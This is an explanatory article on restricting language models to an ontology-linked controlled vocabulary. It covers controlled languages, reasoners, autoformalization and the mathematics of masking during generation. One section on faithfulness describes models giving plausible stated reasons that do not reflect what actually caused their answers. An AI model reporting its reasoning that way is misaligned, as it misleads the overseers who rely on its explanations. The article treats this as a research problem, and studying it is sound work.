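# Training language models to answer only in a controlled vocabulary tied to an ontology

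## What it means to answer in a controlled vocabulary

A language model normally answers in whatever words its training has made likely. A developer can instead limit it to a fixed list of words, each defined in advance. Technical writers in the aircraft industry already work this way, using a restricted English called Simplified Technical English. For language models, the aim is to help people supervise what a model tells them. The permitted words can also be the terms of an ontology, which is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. A program can then check parts of each answer for contradictions, and a reader can look up what each word means.

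### How a model picks its words

Most current language models consist of a decoder, which produces text one token at a time. A token is the unit the model reads and writes, often a piece of a word rather than a whole one. At each step the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given all the tokens so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, which Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, take as the starting point for their survey of ways to steer a model:

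P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that, by default, a model can choose any token in its vocabulary at every step. After "The kettle is", for instance, a model might give "hot" a probability of 0.5, "boiling" 0.3 and "on" 0.1, and spread the last 0.1 over tens of thousands of other tokens. Nearly all of those would make no sense here, but none has a probability of exactly zero.

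The two main ways to narrow the choice are fine-tuning and masking, which developers can combine. Fine-tuning is further training for a particular behaviour. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine the probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers; a developer can also reward good answers and penalise bad ones. If the examples always use "hot" and never "boiling", the probability of "boiling" might fall from 0.3 to 0.001. It will not reach zero, so a fine-tuned model may keep to the list nearly all the time, but this is not guaranteed. Masking sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero at each step of generation, without changing the weights. This gives a guarantee, at least about tokens, but the model has not been trained to write without the forbidden words.

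### Which kind of restriction

A controlled lexicon is a list of permitted words, usually with one permitted meaning for each. It excludes every other word, including words that nobody thought about, such as the name of a new drug that a patient wants to ask about. A list of forbidden words has the opposite problem, since a ban on fifty insults still allows any insult that people coin later. Kuhn (2015), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, makes the same distinction between proscriptive rules, which define what writers may not do, and prescriptive rules, which define what they may. Researchers often mean something less strict by controlling a model's vocabulary. Liang and colleagues use the term for two tasks, including certain keywords in a text and keeping certain terms out of it. A model can do both and still choose its other words freely from the rest of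 English.

Restricting grammar or layout is different from restricting vocabulary. A developer who requires answers in JSON, a standard data format, fixes where the brackets and quotation marks go but not the words between them. Much constrained generation restricts form in this way, by masking any token that would break a grammar or template. *GrammarRL* (2026) used rewards to train models to write well under such grammars, which raised the quality of the constrained output by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks. This gives some reason to think that a model does better under a restriction it has trained for, but the figure is for restrictions on form and should not be applied to word lists. Some systems blur the boundary by letting a model write only the valid names of software functions, which amount to a small controlled vocabulary.

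Other controls apply to tone, topic or difficulty. A model told to write for beginners will probably use short, common words, but there is no list to check its answer against.

### Controlled languages, ontologies and reasoners

A word list has no grammar of its own. Kuhn therefore separates a controlled vocabulary, which is a standard collection of terms, from a controlled natural language, which can also restrict how the terms combine into sentences. Kuhn's definition of the latter has four parts:

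- the language builds on exactly one natural language, such as English;
- it is more restrictive than that language in its words, its grammar or its meanings;
- speakers of the base language can still understand it correctly by intuition, at least to a substantial degree;
- somebody designed it deliberately.

Esperanto fails the first test, and programming languages generally fail the third. Kuhn describes 100 English-based languages that pass, the earliest from 1930, and rates them on five-point scales for precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity. Ordinary English scores 1 for precision and simplicity and 5 for the other two. Propositional logic has the opposite scores. The controlled languages fall in between, and Kuhn sees no strong dependence between any two of the scales, so a more precise language does not necessarily read less naturally.

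Some controlled languages are precise enough to convert unambiguously into a formal language. *Bridging language models and knowledge graphs with controlled natural languages* explores using such a language to let models query a knowledge graph, a store of facts about linked entities. The proposal here would instead use a controlled language for models' answers to people.

Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2026), in *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models*, describe an ontology as a logic-based representation of concepts and their relationships. An ontology lists classes (City), individuals (Paris) and relations (is located in), together with axioms that state how these may combine. A reasoner is a program that derives the consequences of the axioms and detects contradictions. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026) lists errors that one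 reasoner, HermiT, detects. One is making Restaurant a subclass of City when the two should never overlap. Another is having one rule that every trip has at least one day and a second that lets a trip have none. HermiT also finds any class that could never have a member, which usually means that two axioms conflict.

### Two kinds of metalanguage

The definition of a word has to be written in some language. A language for stating the meanings of expressions in another language is called a metalanguage, and the proposal could draw on two very different ones.

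The first example, Natural Semantic Metalanguage, is general. This approach, originated by the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, starts from semantic primes, which are word meanings that the theory holds to be undefinable and shared by most or all languages. Goddard (2016) counts sixty-five primes in *Semantic molecules and their role in NSM lexical definitions*, including "someone", "want", "good", "because" and "if". An explication is a paraphrase of a word's meaning written mainly in primes. A shortened explication of "someone broke something" might be: "this someone did something to this thing; because of this, something happened to it in one moment; after this, it was not one thing anymore".

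Explications of complicated words would be very long if they used only primes. Linguists therefore allow semantic molecules, which Griffith University's *Semantic molecules* describes as non-primitive meanings that serve as units inside more complex ones. Molecules can depend on other molecules, as when the meaning of "drink" draws on "water", which in turn draws on "mouth". In *NSM in a nutshell*, researchers who advocate the approach claim that explications are precise, easy to translate and intelligible to people with no training in linguistics. Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models*, have since used language models to write explications.

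The second metalanguage belongs to a domain and consists of an ontology's terms. What a term means, for the reasoner's purposes, is whatever the axioms state about it. Here is an axiom from Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2026), in *Ontology-Driven Control of Conversational Agents with a Use-Case for Job Interview Practice*, who built a chatbot that plays a recruiter:

`MaxB_UserUtterance and PhaseTwoUtterance SubClassOf nextCharacteristic value A2`

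A and B are bands on the European scale of language proficiency, with A for beginners. The line means that if the user's best English over the last three turns was in band B and the interview is in its second phase, the chatbot's next reply should be at level A2. People need this explanation to understand the line, though a reasoner can process it as written.

Semantic primes, by contrast, are readable and cover most everyday subjects, but they come with no rules of inference. Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* (2017) sets out which combinations of primes are well formed, but not which statements follow from others. A program could therefore use it to check an answer's wording but not its content.

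### One question, three answers

Take an ordinary question: can a dog eat chocolate? In free English a good answer might be:

> No. Chocolate contains theobromine, a stimulant that dogs break down slowly, and enough of it can kill them. Dark chocolate is more dangerous than milk chocolate. If your dog has eaten some, it's best to call a vet and tell them how much it ate.

This version is the most useful to the owner because it gives the cause, ranks the risks and explains what to do next. It is also the hardest to check by program, because "enough" and "dangerous" have no fixed meaning and the same content could be worded in many other ways. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that even for mathematical proofs, no known algorithm is sound and complete for judging an argument in arbitrary prose.

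In words close to the semantic primes, the answer becomes:

> If a dog eats chocolate, something bad can happen inside this dog's body. Because of this, some time after, this dog can feel something very bad. If this dog eats much chocolate, this dog can die because of this. It is bad if a dog eats chocolate.

A young child could follow this, and its meaning should survive translation into almost any language. "Dog", "eat" and "chocolate" are molecules here, not primes, and a strict author would have to explicate each. But the text loses important information. It omits theobromine, and could mention the vet only by using another molecule. It also omits the comparison of dark with milk chocolate, because Griffith University excludes comparatives of the "better than" type from explications, along with relative clauses and even the words "and" and "or". "Something bad" has to cover both an upset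 stomach and a fatal heart rhythm.

For the third version, suppose that an ontology already contains these axioms:

- `Chocolate SubClassOf contains some Theobromine`
- `contains some Theobromine SubClassOf UnsafeForDogs`
- `UnsafeForDogs DisjointWith SafeForDogs`

The model's whole answer is then one line:

`Chocolate SubClassOf UnsafeForDogs`

A reasoner can confirm this automatically because it follows from the first two axioms. If the model had chosen `SafeForDogs`, the reasoner would have inferred that chocolate is both safe and unsafe. The third axiom rules that out, so the chocolate class could have no members, and the program would report a conflict. The answer leaves out dose, urgency and advice. White chocolate, which has barely any theobromine, gets the same verdict as baking chocolate.

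A reasoner also cannot detect a false statement if the ontology lacks the axioms to contradict it. Suppose the model asserts `Grape SubClassOf SafeForDogs`, and the ontology has a class for grapes but no axiom on whether dogs can eat them. Grapes can poison dogs, so the statement is false, but the reasoner can report only that it does not follow from the axioms. *OA-RAG* (2026) lets a model check statements against an ontology while it works, and returns either "entailed" or "not entailed". A supervisor could accept only entailed statements, but then the model could never say anything the ontology did not already imply, which would prevent it from answering many of the questions people bring to an assistant.

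### The full proposal, and which steps have tests behind them

The one-line answer would not suit a dog owner, so a workable design would more likely use plain sentences, such as "Chocolate is unsafe for dogs". The main words would be ontology terms, and the grammar would be simple enough for a program to recover the formal line. The full proposal has four steps.

1. Choose the lexicon. It needs small grammatical words, a core of general words near the primes, and the terms of one or more ontologies. Somebody also has to decide how a missing word gets added.
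2. Tie each word to one definition: an explication for a general word, axioms for an ontology term.
3. Train the model to answer within the lexicon, through example answers or rewards, perhaps with masking during generation as a backstop.
4. Check the output. One program looks for words that are not on the list. Another turns the sentences into ontology statements, and a reasoner tests those. An answer that fails goes back to the model or on to a person.

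People have carried out versions of the first two steps for decades, mostly for human writers. Researchers have tested the third directly. *Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation* (2026) trained models to converse with schoolchildren learning English while keeping to graded word lists, though the lists were not tied to an ontology.

Other researchers have tested the fourth step on models that write freely. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning* (2025) uses a small statistical model to translate ordinary sentences into logical statements, runs HermiT on the result, and sends an explanation of any inconsistency back to the language model. *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (2026) does much the same for definitions in biomedical ontologies. It extracts relations from each draft, looks up the terms, runs a reasoner and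 requests repairs. Both depend on an accurate translation from English into logic, because otherwise the reasoner checks something the model never wrote. A restricted lexicon should make the translation more reliable, which is much of the reason to combine the third and fourth steps.

As of early December 2026, no published system appears to join all four steps in a general assistant, though several join some of them. Gendron and colleagues combine an ontology, a reasoner and a fine-tuned chat model in their two papers, and in the newer one they report finding no comparable approaches in the literature. However, their ontology describes properties of the conversation, such as how hard the language is or whether the tone is positive. The model can use any words to produce those properties, and the reasoner does not check whether the recruiter's remarks are true.

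Among question-answering systems, the closest match, as described, comes from chemical engineering. Su's *Bridging Symbolic and Neural Reasoning* describes a model fine-tuned on question-and-answer templates from the field's COPE ontology, with a decoding stage that constrains outputs to ontology-linked terms and a "citation gate" for factual grounding. *Integrating Ontologies with Large Language Models for Enhanced Control Systems* (2025), which uses the same ontology, reports markedly less invented content after such fine-tuning. This work covers a good part of the proposal, but for only one technical subject.

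The other close case has firmer numbers on vocabulary, but its output is RDF, a format for machine-readable statements, rather than answers for people to read. Tesseract Academy's *An open language model for IES4 data* describes a model fine-tuned to the terms of a British defence and security ontology. The developer also tested it with a validator that returns errors so the output can be repaired. In the developer's own tests, fine-tuning alone raised the share of output that conformed to the ontology's terms from 0 to 88.6% on familiar kinds of scenario, and to only about 30% on unfamiliar ones. For a sister model, described in *An open, conformant language model for biomedical knowledge graphs*, the developer reports that the validator rejects every term from outside the ontology. The model will still try to encode a nonsensical relationship if a user asks for one, and the developer warns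 against treating its output as a source of biomedical truth.

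## The argument that restricted answers can be read and checked

The case for restricting a model's answers depends on four claims: every word on a finite list can be defined, answers written in defined words are less ambiguous, a program can translate such answers into logical statements, and a reasoner can test those statements. If all four hold, people can look up what an answer means and catch some of its errors without knowing how the model produced it. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, suggest that translating models' outputs and reasoning into logic could allow real-time monitoring. But each of the four claims requires more than a word list.

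### Defining the whole list

A glossary can define every word in a 2,000-word vocabulary, which isn't possible for all of English because it gains new words all the time. But definitions also consist of words, so they can be circular. If one entry defines "valve" as a device that controls flow, and another defines "flow" as what a valve controls, a reader who knows neither word can't learn what either means.

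Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, studied this problem by treating dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. They looked for grounding sets, which are sets of words from which a reader could learn all the others by looking up definitions in the right order. A grounding set must include at least one word from every circular chain of definitions. The smallest contained about 1% of a dictionary's words, so a fairly small core might support a large defined vocabulary. However, the researchers ignored grammar and used only the first meaning of each word, so although the definitions connect, a reader might still find some of them hard to follow.

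Lexicographers do not always keep to the core vocabulary they choose. The Longman and Cambridge dictionaries for learners are meant to define everything with 2,000 common words, but Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that both dictionaries used other words in some definitions and left some words undefined. A program can find these problems, so anyone building a controlled lexicon should probably use one to check the definitions as well as the model's answers.

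The core words must get their meaning from somewhere other than definitions. Everyday words might get theirs from experience, or from the semantic primes if those are as universal as their proponents believe. An ontology's axioms relate its terms to one another, but somebody still has to connect the name "V12" to a particular valve in a plant. Kuhn leaves this problem out of the survey's precision scale, arguing that it affects every language, including formal ones.

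### Reducing ambiguity

Common words make a list easy to read, but they tend to have more meanings than rare ones. *The origins of Zipf's meaning-frequency law* (2018) describes this pattern as confirmed in several languages. A list of common words therefore needs to fix a sense for each one. Caterpillar, the machinery company, did this in the 1970s with a controlled English of 800 to 1,000 words, in which "right" meant only the opposite of "left". According to Kuhn's survey, many of the other words were still so broad that readers had to work out their meaning from context.

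Giving each word a single meaning also doesn't remove grammatical ambiguity. "Operators can shut valves with red handles" might describe how to shut the valves or which valves to shut. Kuhn gives Simplified Technical English, the aircraft industry's language, 2 out of 5 for precision because programs cannot interpret it reliably. Attempto Controlled English, which has strict rules of grammar and interpretation, gets a 4. A program can translate any sentence in it into logic the same way every time. Across the 100 languages in Kuhn's survey, more precise languages tend to be less natural (a correlation of −0.67) and less expressive (−0.66), although Kuhn sees no reason in principle why a precise language must read unnaturally.

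A sentence with only one official meaning can still mislead people who expect another. Kuhn (2009), in *How Controlled English can Improve Semantic Wikis*, tested AceWiki, a website where users build an ontology by writing Attempto sentences. In Attempto, "a student studies at a university" means that at least one student does, but people tend to write it when they mean every student. Six students made this mistake in 23 of 113 sentences, even after a 45-minute lesson. Kuhn then added a prompt for users to choose the meaning they intended. The test was small and covered only writing, but readers could presumably make the same mistake and take "a pump needs oil" as a statement about all pumps.

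### Turning sentences into logic

A logical formula means nothing definite on its own. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, argue that it needs an ontology with three parts, which they call the signature, the labelling and the theory. For a small plant, these might be:

- the permitted symbols: `V12`, `Valve` and `Pump`;
- the intended meaning of each symbol, such as "x is a valve" for `Valve(x)`;
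- background axioms, such as ∀x (Valve(x) → ¬Pump(x)), which means that no valve is a pump.

With these in place, "V12 is a pump" becomes `Pump(V12)`. A fixed parser can translate sentences written in a language like Attempto. For other sentences, a language model can attempt the translation, and there is good evidence that a word list helps. Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025), in *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, trained several models to turn English sentences into logic. The best model produced a formula equivalent to the reference 38.8% of the time when it had to invent its own names for classes and relations. Matching up similarly spelled names raised this to 54.8%, so naming caused many of the failures. When the model received a list of the names each formula needed, it reached 70.3%, and adding irrelevant names from five other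 formulas lowered this only to about 69%. A real ontology may have thousands of terms, though, so choosing the right ones could be harder than this test suggests.

Newer models do better. Brunello and colleagues report strong translation by several chat models when the vocabulary comes with the task, and their 2026 survey reaches the same conclusion about frontier reasoning models. The remaining errors can be hard to notice. On *LogicSkills*, a 2026 benchmark, models translated about 70% of sentences correctly on average, and half of the 1,803 wrong formulas were well formed but had the wrong meaning. For example, a translator that turns "every valve is shut" into "some valve is shut" still produces a well-formed formula. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) points out that standard parsers and theorem provers cannot detect this kind of error.

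One partial remedy is to translate a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then compare the two formulas. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using models to translate and a solver to compare. Rules that failed the comparison had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed, according to a separate language-based measure. The check is useful, but Amrollahi and colleagues call agreement "necessary but not sufficient" because both formulas can contain the same mistake.

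A controlled language with a fixed parser avoids most of this uncertainty, but some ordinary statements do not fit its logic. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) gives the example "John seeks a unicorn", which the first-order logic behind Attempto would represent as though a particular unicorn existed and John was seeking it. "The operator is looking for a leak" has the same problem, since there may be no leak. Even a sentence that the parser handles may be too complex for the reasoner. AceWiki accepts "No ocean borders every continent", but its reasoner cannot process it, so the site marks the sentence with a red triangle and leaves it out of the reasoning. A supervisor would need a similar mark on a model's answers to tell untested sentences from those that passed.

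### Four answers about a valve

Suppose that a plant's ontology contains four lines:

- `Valve DisjointWith Pump`
- `Open DisjointWith Shut`
- `V12 Type Valve`
- `controls Domain Valve`

The last line means that only valves control things. In the plant, V12 is shut and P3 is a pump, but nobody has recorded either fact. A model then gives four answers. Each answer is checked against the word list and, if it passes, goes to a reasoner.

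| Answer | True in the plant? | Word list | Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| V12 is a pump | No | Passes | Contradiction |
| V12 is open | No | Passes | No contradiction |
| V12 is a regulator | Possibly | Fails | Not run |
| P3 controls V12 | No | Passes | No contradiction; infers that P3 is a valve |

The proposal handles errors like "V12 is a pump" well. The ontology already lists V12 as a valve, and nothing can be both a valve and a pump, so the reasoner reports a contradiction and can identify the lines that cause it.

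"V12 is open" is just as false, but it passes. The reasoner could catch it only if the ontology recorded that V12 is shut and contained the axiom that nothing is both open and shut. Somebody would also have to keep the record up to date. If an operator opened the valve and the record still listed it as shut, the reasoner would reject the answer even though it was now true.

"V12 is a regulator" fails because "regulator" is not on the list. This is a closed-world check, which treats anything missing from the list as an error. The answer may well be true, since some regulators are valves, but the check only tests whether the word has been declared. A model limited to the list would have to call V12 a valve, which is correct but less specific.

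Ontology reasoners normally make the opposite, open-world assumption that a statement missing from the ontology may still be true. If "regulator" did reach the reasoner, it would be a new class with no axioms, so nothing would conflict with it. The same would happen with a misspelling or an invented term.

Tesseract Academy's *Foundry-grade guarantees for machine-authored ontologies* directly compares the two approaches. The company inserted made-up identifiers that looked genuine into two biomedical ontologies with 2,889 declared classes between them. A validator that the company describes as open-world passed every graph containing a made-up identifier, while a closed-world check caught all of them and raised no false alarms. These are the company's own results, and a perfect score is unsurprising when the test amounts to looking up a name in a list. They are still a good reason to run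 both checks, though neither would necessarily catch a genuine identifier used in the wrong place.

An open-world reasoner can accept a wrong answer when the record is incomplete. Given the answer "P3 controls V12" and a rule that only valves control things, the reasoner infers that P3 is a valve, even if P3 is not on record as one. Many people would expect it to reject the answer. It reports a contradiction only if the ontology also lists P3 as a pump, or as something else that cannot be a valve. If the system stores the answer, the mistake can spread, because the true statement "P3 is a pump" will now contradict the ontology.

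A developer could add a closed-world rule that P3 must be on record as a valve before an answer can say it controls anything. This would catch the error but also reject true answers about any valve that nobody had classified yet. The rule makes sense for a complete equipment register, but it would probably reject too many true answers in a field such as medicine, where much is unknown or unrecorded.

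### Do errors build up over a long answer?

Some researchers want these checks because they expect language models to become unreliable as their answers get longer. Monti, Kutz and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies*, present an argument that they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Let p be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is correct only if this never happens:

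P(correct) = (1 − p)ⁿ

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an error rate of 1% per token. A 100-token answer is then correct only 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. At 500 tokens the figure would be below 1%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, with the same probability p at every token whatever came before. If the probability can vary, the result is still a product, but each token has its own error rate:

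P(correct) = (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₙ)

Here pₜ is the chance that token t makes an answer wrong when it was correct up to that point. If pₜ shrinks quickly enough as the answer goes on, the product levels off well above zero. Both versions also assume that a model cannot recover from a mistake, but models often correct themselves partway through an answer.

Real errors are not independent, which can make matters worse or better. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that after a mistake, a model bases its next tokens on text that contains the mistake, so one error can lead to more. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks and found that earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones. In its formula for the results, errors can compound until accuracy drops suddenly beyond a certain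 length.

Arbuzov and colleagues make the more optimistic case. They cite research finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context, and argue that most serious errors occur at such key tokens. They replace the single error rate with two:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

An answer has k key tokens with error rate e_key, and its other tokens have a much lower rate, e_non. Suppose that a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and that errors elsewhere are negligible. The answer is then correct about 82% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens carried the same 1% risk. This depends on the number of key tokens growing more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues expect that it does, but they have not fitted the formula to data from any one benchmark. The original formula, which gives every token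 the same error rate, is therefore a poor basis for predicting that long answers must fail, although a longer answer still contains more claims that could be wrong.

Monti and colleagues propose using an ontology to correct a model's answers in a loop that translates each answer into logic, tests it and returns any conflict to the model. Their prompt also asks for a short answer in simple terms that the ontology contains, and a program can build the feedback from a minimal set of conflicting statements. Other researchers have since built the same kind of loop with HermiT.

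This requires an ontology for every subject that users ask about, a reasoner, and programs to translate in both directions. Monti and colleagues note that existing tools can do the translation if the model answers in controlled English, which is a practical argument for restricting its language. The procedure also relies on the model to respond sensibly when told that it has contradicted itself, and they doubted that the models of 2024 could do so. Their paper is a roadmap and does not test the design.

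How much a loop like this helps depends on how many wrong answers contradict the ontology. In the case where 37% of answers are correct, a reasoner that caught 80% of the wrong ones and rejected no right ones would pass about half of all answers, and three-quarters of those would be correct. The 80% is invented for illustration, and the reasoner would catch far fewer if the ontology had few disjointness axioms or recorded facts. A small vocabulary may also need several words where ordinary English needs one. If each extra word adds some risk of error, the restriction could cancel part of the benefit.

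### Consistency, truth and faithful reports

An answer is consistent with an ontology if the two can be true together, and it is true if it matches the world. "V12 is open" was consistent but false. A true answer can also be inconsistent if the ontology is wrong. If somebody had entered V12 as a valve by mistake, the reasoner would reject the correct answer that it is a pump. Reasoners can find axioms that conflict with one another, but an ontology without conflicts can still describe the plant badly or be too coarse. Brunello and colleagues give the example of an ontology with a single term for having passed some exam, which cannot record which exam a student passed. They found no work on translation into first-order logic that directly evaluates the quality of the vocabulary. Researchers generally assume that the terms are adequate if the formulas are correct.

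Restricting a model to a fixed list of words also does not ensure that it uses them as defined. A reasoner would draw the same conclusions if `Valve` were renamed `C1`, because it works only with the axioms. The written definitions are for people, and the model has learned its words mostly from ordinary text. Suppose a plant's lexicon defines "isolated" as "shut and locked". A model might call a valve isolated because it stands far from the others. Both checks could pass, and an operator who trusted the definition would believe the valve was locked. Fine-tuning on the lexicon may reduce such mismatches, but testing for them requires comparing the model's use of a word with the facts in many situations.

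Finally, a true answer may not report what caused the model to give it. Suppose an operator asks whether to start P3 and the model replies, "No. V12 is shut." The ontology now records that V12 is shut, so the reason passes every check. But the model may have replied "no" because the operator's wording suggested worry, and it might have said "no" even with V12 open. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since an explanation can be coherent and persuasive without being faithful. Reasoning that a model writes out before answering can also be unfaithful. *State over Tokens* (2025) reviews evidence that such reasoning can omit factors that affected the answer, and that its words may not play the role that readers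 assume.

Models' explanations are still useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, they help other models predict what the explaining model will do. However, about 7% of explanations from frontier models, and 15% from small ones, were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. Those explanations were in free English. A controlled vocabulary might make explanations clearer without making them more faithful, and could even make a faithful one impossible if it has no word for whatever influenced the model. To find out whether V12 really was the reason for an answer, somebody would have to change the valve's recorded state, or the tone of the question, and see whether the answer changed.

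## The mathematics of blocking words during generation

A developer can restrict a model to listed words by blocking all others while it writes. The arithmetic for a single token is simple. Most of the difficulty arises because tokens are not words, and because a choice that looks harmless at one step can leave the model with nothing sensible to write at the next.

### One step of masking

Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, describe masking as a loop. The program works out which tokens may come next, rules out the rest, lets the model pick, and updates its record of where the text has got to. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to token x. The program adds up the probabilities of all the permitted tokens to get a total, Z, and then divides each of them by it:

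- q(x) = p(x) / Z if x is permitted
- q(x) = 0 if x is forbidden

After "The kettle is", the model in the earlier example gave "hot" a probability of 0.5, "boiling" 0.3 and "on" 0.1. If only "hot" and "on" are permitted, Z is 0.6. The new probabilities are 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 for "hot" and 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17 for "on", so "hot" is still five times as likely as "on".

Z shows how much the mask interferes. If Z is close to 1, the model would probably have chosen a permitted token anyway. If it is 0.01, the mask has blocked tokens that held 99% of the probability. Masking and calculating Z both require access to the token probabilities, so an outside supervisor cannot mask a model whose provider keeps them private.

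### From a word list to an automaton over tokens

The list contains whole words, but the model writes tokens, which can be parts of words. Suppose the list contains "safe" and "unable" but not "unsafe", and the model's tokens include "un", "able" and "safe". A simple mask might permit every token that occurs in a listed word. The model could then write "un" followed by "safe", producing "unsafe", which is not on the list and means the opposite of "safe".

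Krishnan, Alabi and Klakow (2023) used this kind of mask on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *On the N-gram Approximation of Pre-trained Language Models*. They limited the model to the word pieces found in a set of training texts, but it still produced words that were not in those texts, typically by adding prefixes and endings. This suited their purpose of generating varied text for speech recognition, but a controlled lexicon must exclude such words.

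The program therefore has to track how much of a word the model has already written. A finite automaton can do this. It consists of a limited number of states with arrows between them, and each arrow is labelled with a symbol that moves the automaton to another state. For the two-word list, it would work like this:

| Current word so far | Tokens permitted next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "safe", "un", "unable" |
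| "un" | "able" |
| "safe" or "unable" | A space or a full stop |

The first row has both "un" and "unable" because a model can often form the same word from different sequences of tokens. Tokens can also cross word boundaries, since many include the space before a word. Working out all these cases by hand for a list of 2,000 words would be slow and error-prone.

Koo and colleagues found a general solution. They start with an automaton that reads characters and accepts only permitted text. They combine it with a transducer, an automaton that also produces output, to convert each token into its characters. The resulting automaton reads tokens directly, and they prove that every sequence it accepts spells out permitted text. The slow work happens once, before generation, so each step needs little more than a lookup. They also cover more powerful automata with a memory stack, which a controlled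 language with nested clauses may need.

Names and numbers need separate rules because nobody can list them all. One of Koo and colleagues' extensions permits any stretch of text from a given source, such as the user's message. This could let a model repeat the name of a new drug a patient asked about, although the name would still have no definition in the lexicon.

The automaton checks only spelling, so the model can still use a listed word in the wrong sense. Masks can also fail in practice, and *Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation* reports a masked model that sometimes used words outside its list.

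### How masking distorts whole sentences

Suppose that a pump is cavitating, which means that vapour bubbles are forming and collapsing inside it. An operator asks a model what is wrong. The word list includes "bubbles" but not "cavitating", and the model has two ways to start its answer:

- **Opening A, "The pump is", has a probability of 0.9.** It nearly always leads to "cavitating". Permitted continuations have a total probability of only 0.01, and they are wrong answers such as "hot".
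- **Opening B, "There are", has a probability of 0.1.** It leads to "bubbles in the pump" with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise to sentences with unlisted words.

Both openings use only listed words, so the mask blocks neither and the model generates A 90% of the time. It then cannot write "cavitating", so the operator reads that the pump is hot.

Now suppose the model writes whole sentences freely, and a program discards any that contain an unlisted word. The probability that a sentence opens with A and survives is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A's share of the surviving sentences is therefore 0.009/0.099, or about 9%. The surviving sentences follow the true conditional distribution, which is the model's distribution over whole sentences limited to the permitted ones.

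The two procedures differ in what they divide by. Let P(x) be the probability that the unrestricted model writes a permitted sentence x, and let S be the total probability of all permitted sentences:

- Conditioning: P(x) / S
- Masking: P(x) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

Conditioning divides the probability of every permitted sentence by the same number, here 0.099, which makes each about ten times as likely as before. Masking divides a sentence's probability by the Z value at each of its steps. It makes the permitted A sentences 100 times as likely, because Z falls to 0.01 after "The pump is", but the B sentence only 1.1 times as likely. Masking therefore gives the largest increases to sentences that pass through a point where it blocks nearly all of the model's probability.

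*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where no word may exceed five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then has no good way to continue. A word-list automaton would block "mortg" unless a listed word began that way, but it would still let the model write "a 30-year fixed" when the list had no suitable noun to follow.

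In principle, the correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, generating freely from there, would finish with a permitted sentence. That chance is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B, which gives the right ratio of about 1 to 10. But calculating that chance exactly means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, and there are far too many. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) points out that the exact calculation is impractical even when the restriction is a simple automaton, because a language model provides probabilities only for the next token.

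### Getting closer to the true distribution

Rejection sampling is the simplest exact method. The model writes freely, and a program discards answers until one passes. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the expected number of attempts as one divided by the share of answers that pass, which is about ten for the pump. Long answers need many more attempts. If each word had an independent 5% chance of being unlisted, only 0.6% of 100-word answers would pass, and an accepted answer would take about 170 attempts. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked a model for database test files in a strict grammar, and only 2 of 500 followed it.

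Some methods learn from failed attempts. ASAp lowers the probability of paths that have already led to forbidden text, but it can need thousands of samples before it starts to approach the right distribution. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp slows down badly when forbidden sequences are common, because it has to discover each one. They would be very common under a small lexicon. CARS, a method by Parys and colleagues, learns faster by ruling out all the forbidden next tokens at every point an attempt passes through, including those the model did not choose. Its samples follow the true conditional distribution exactly.

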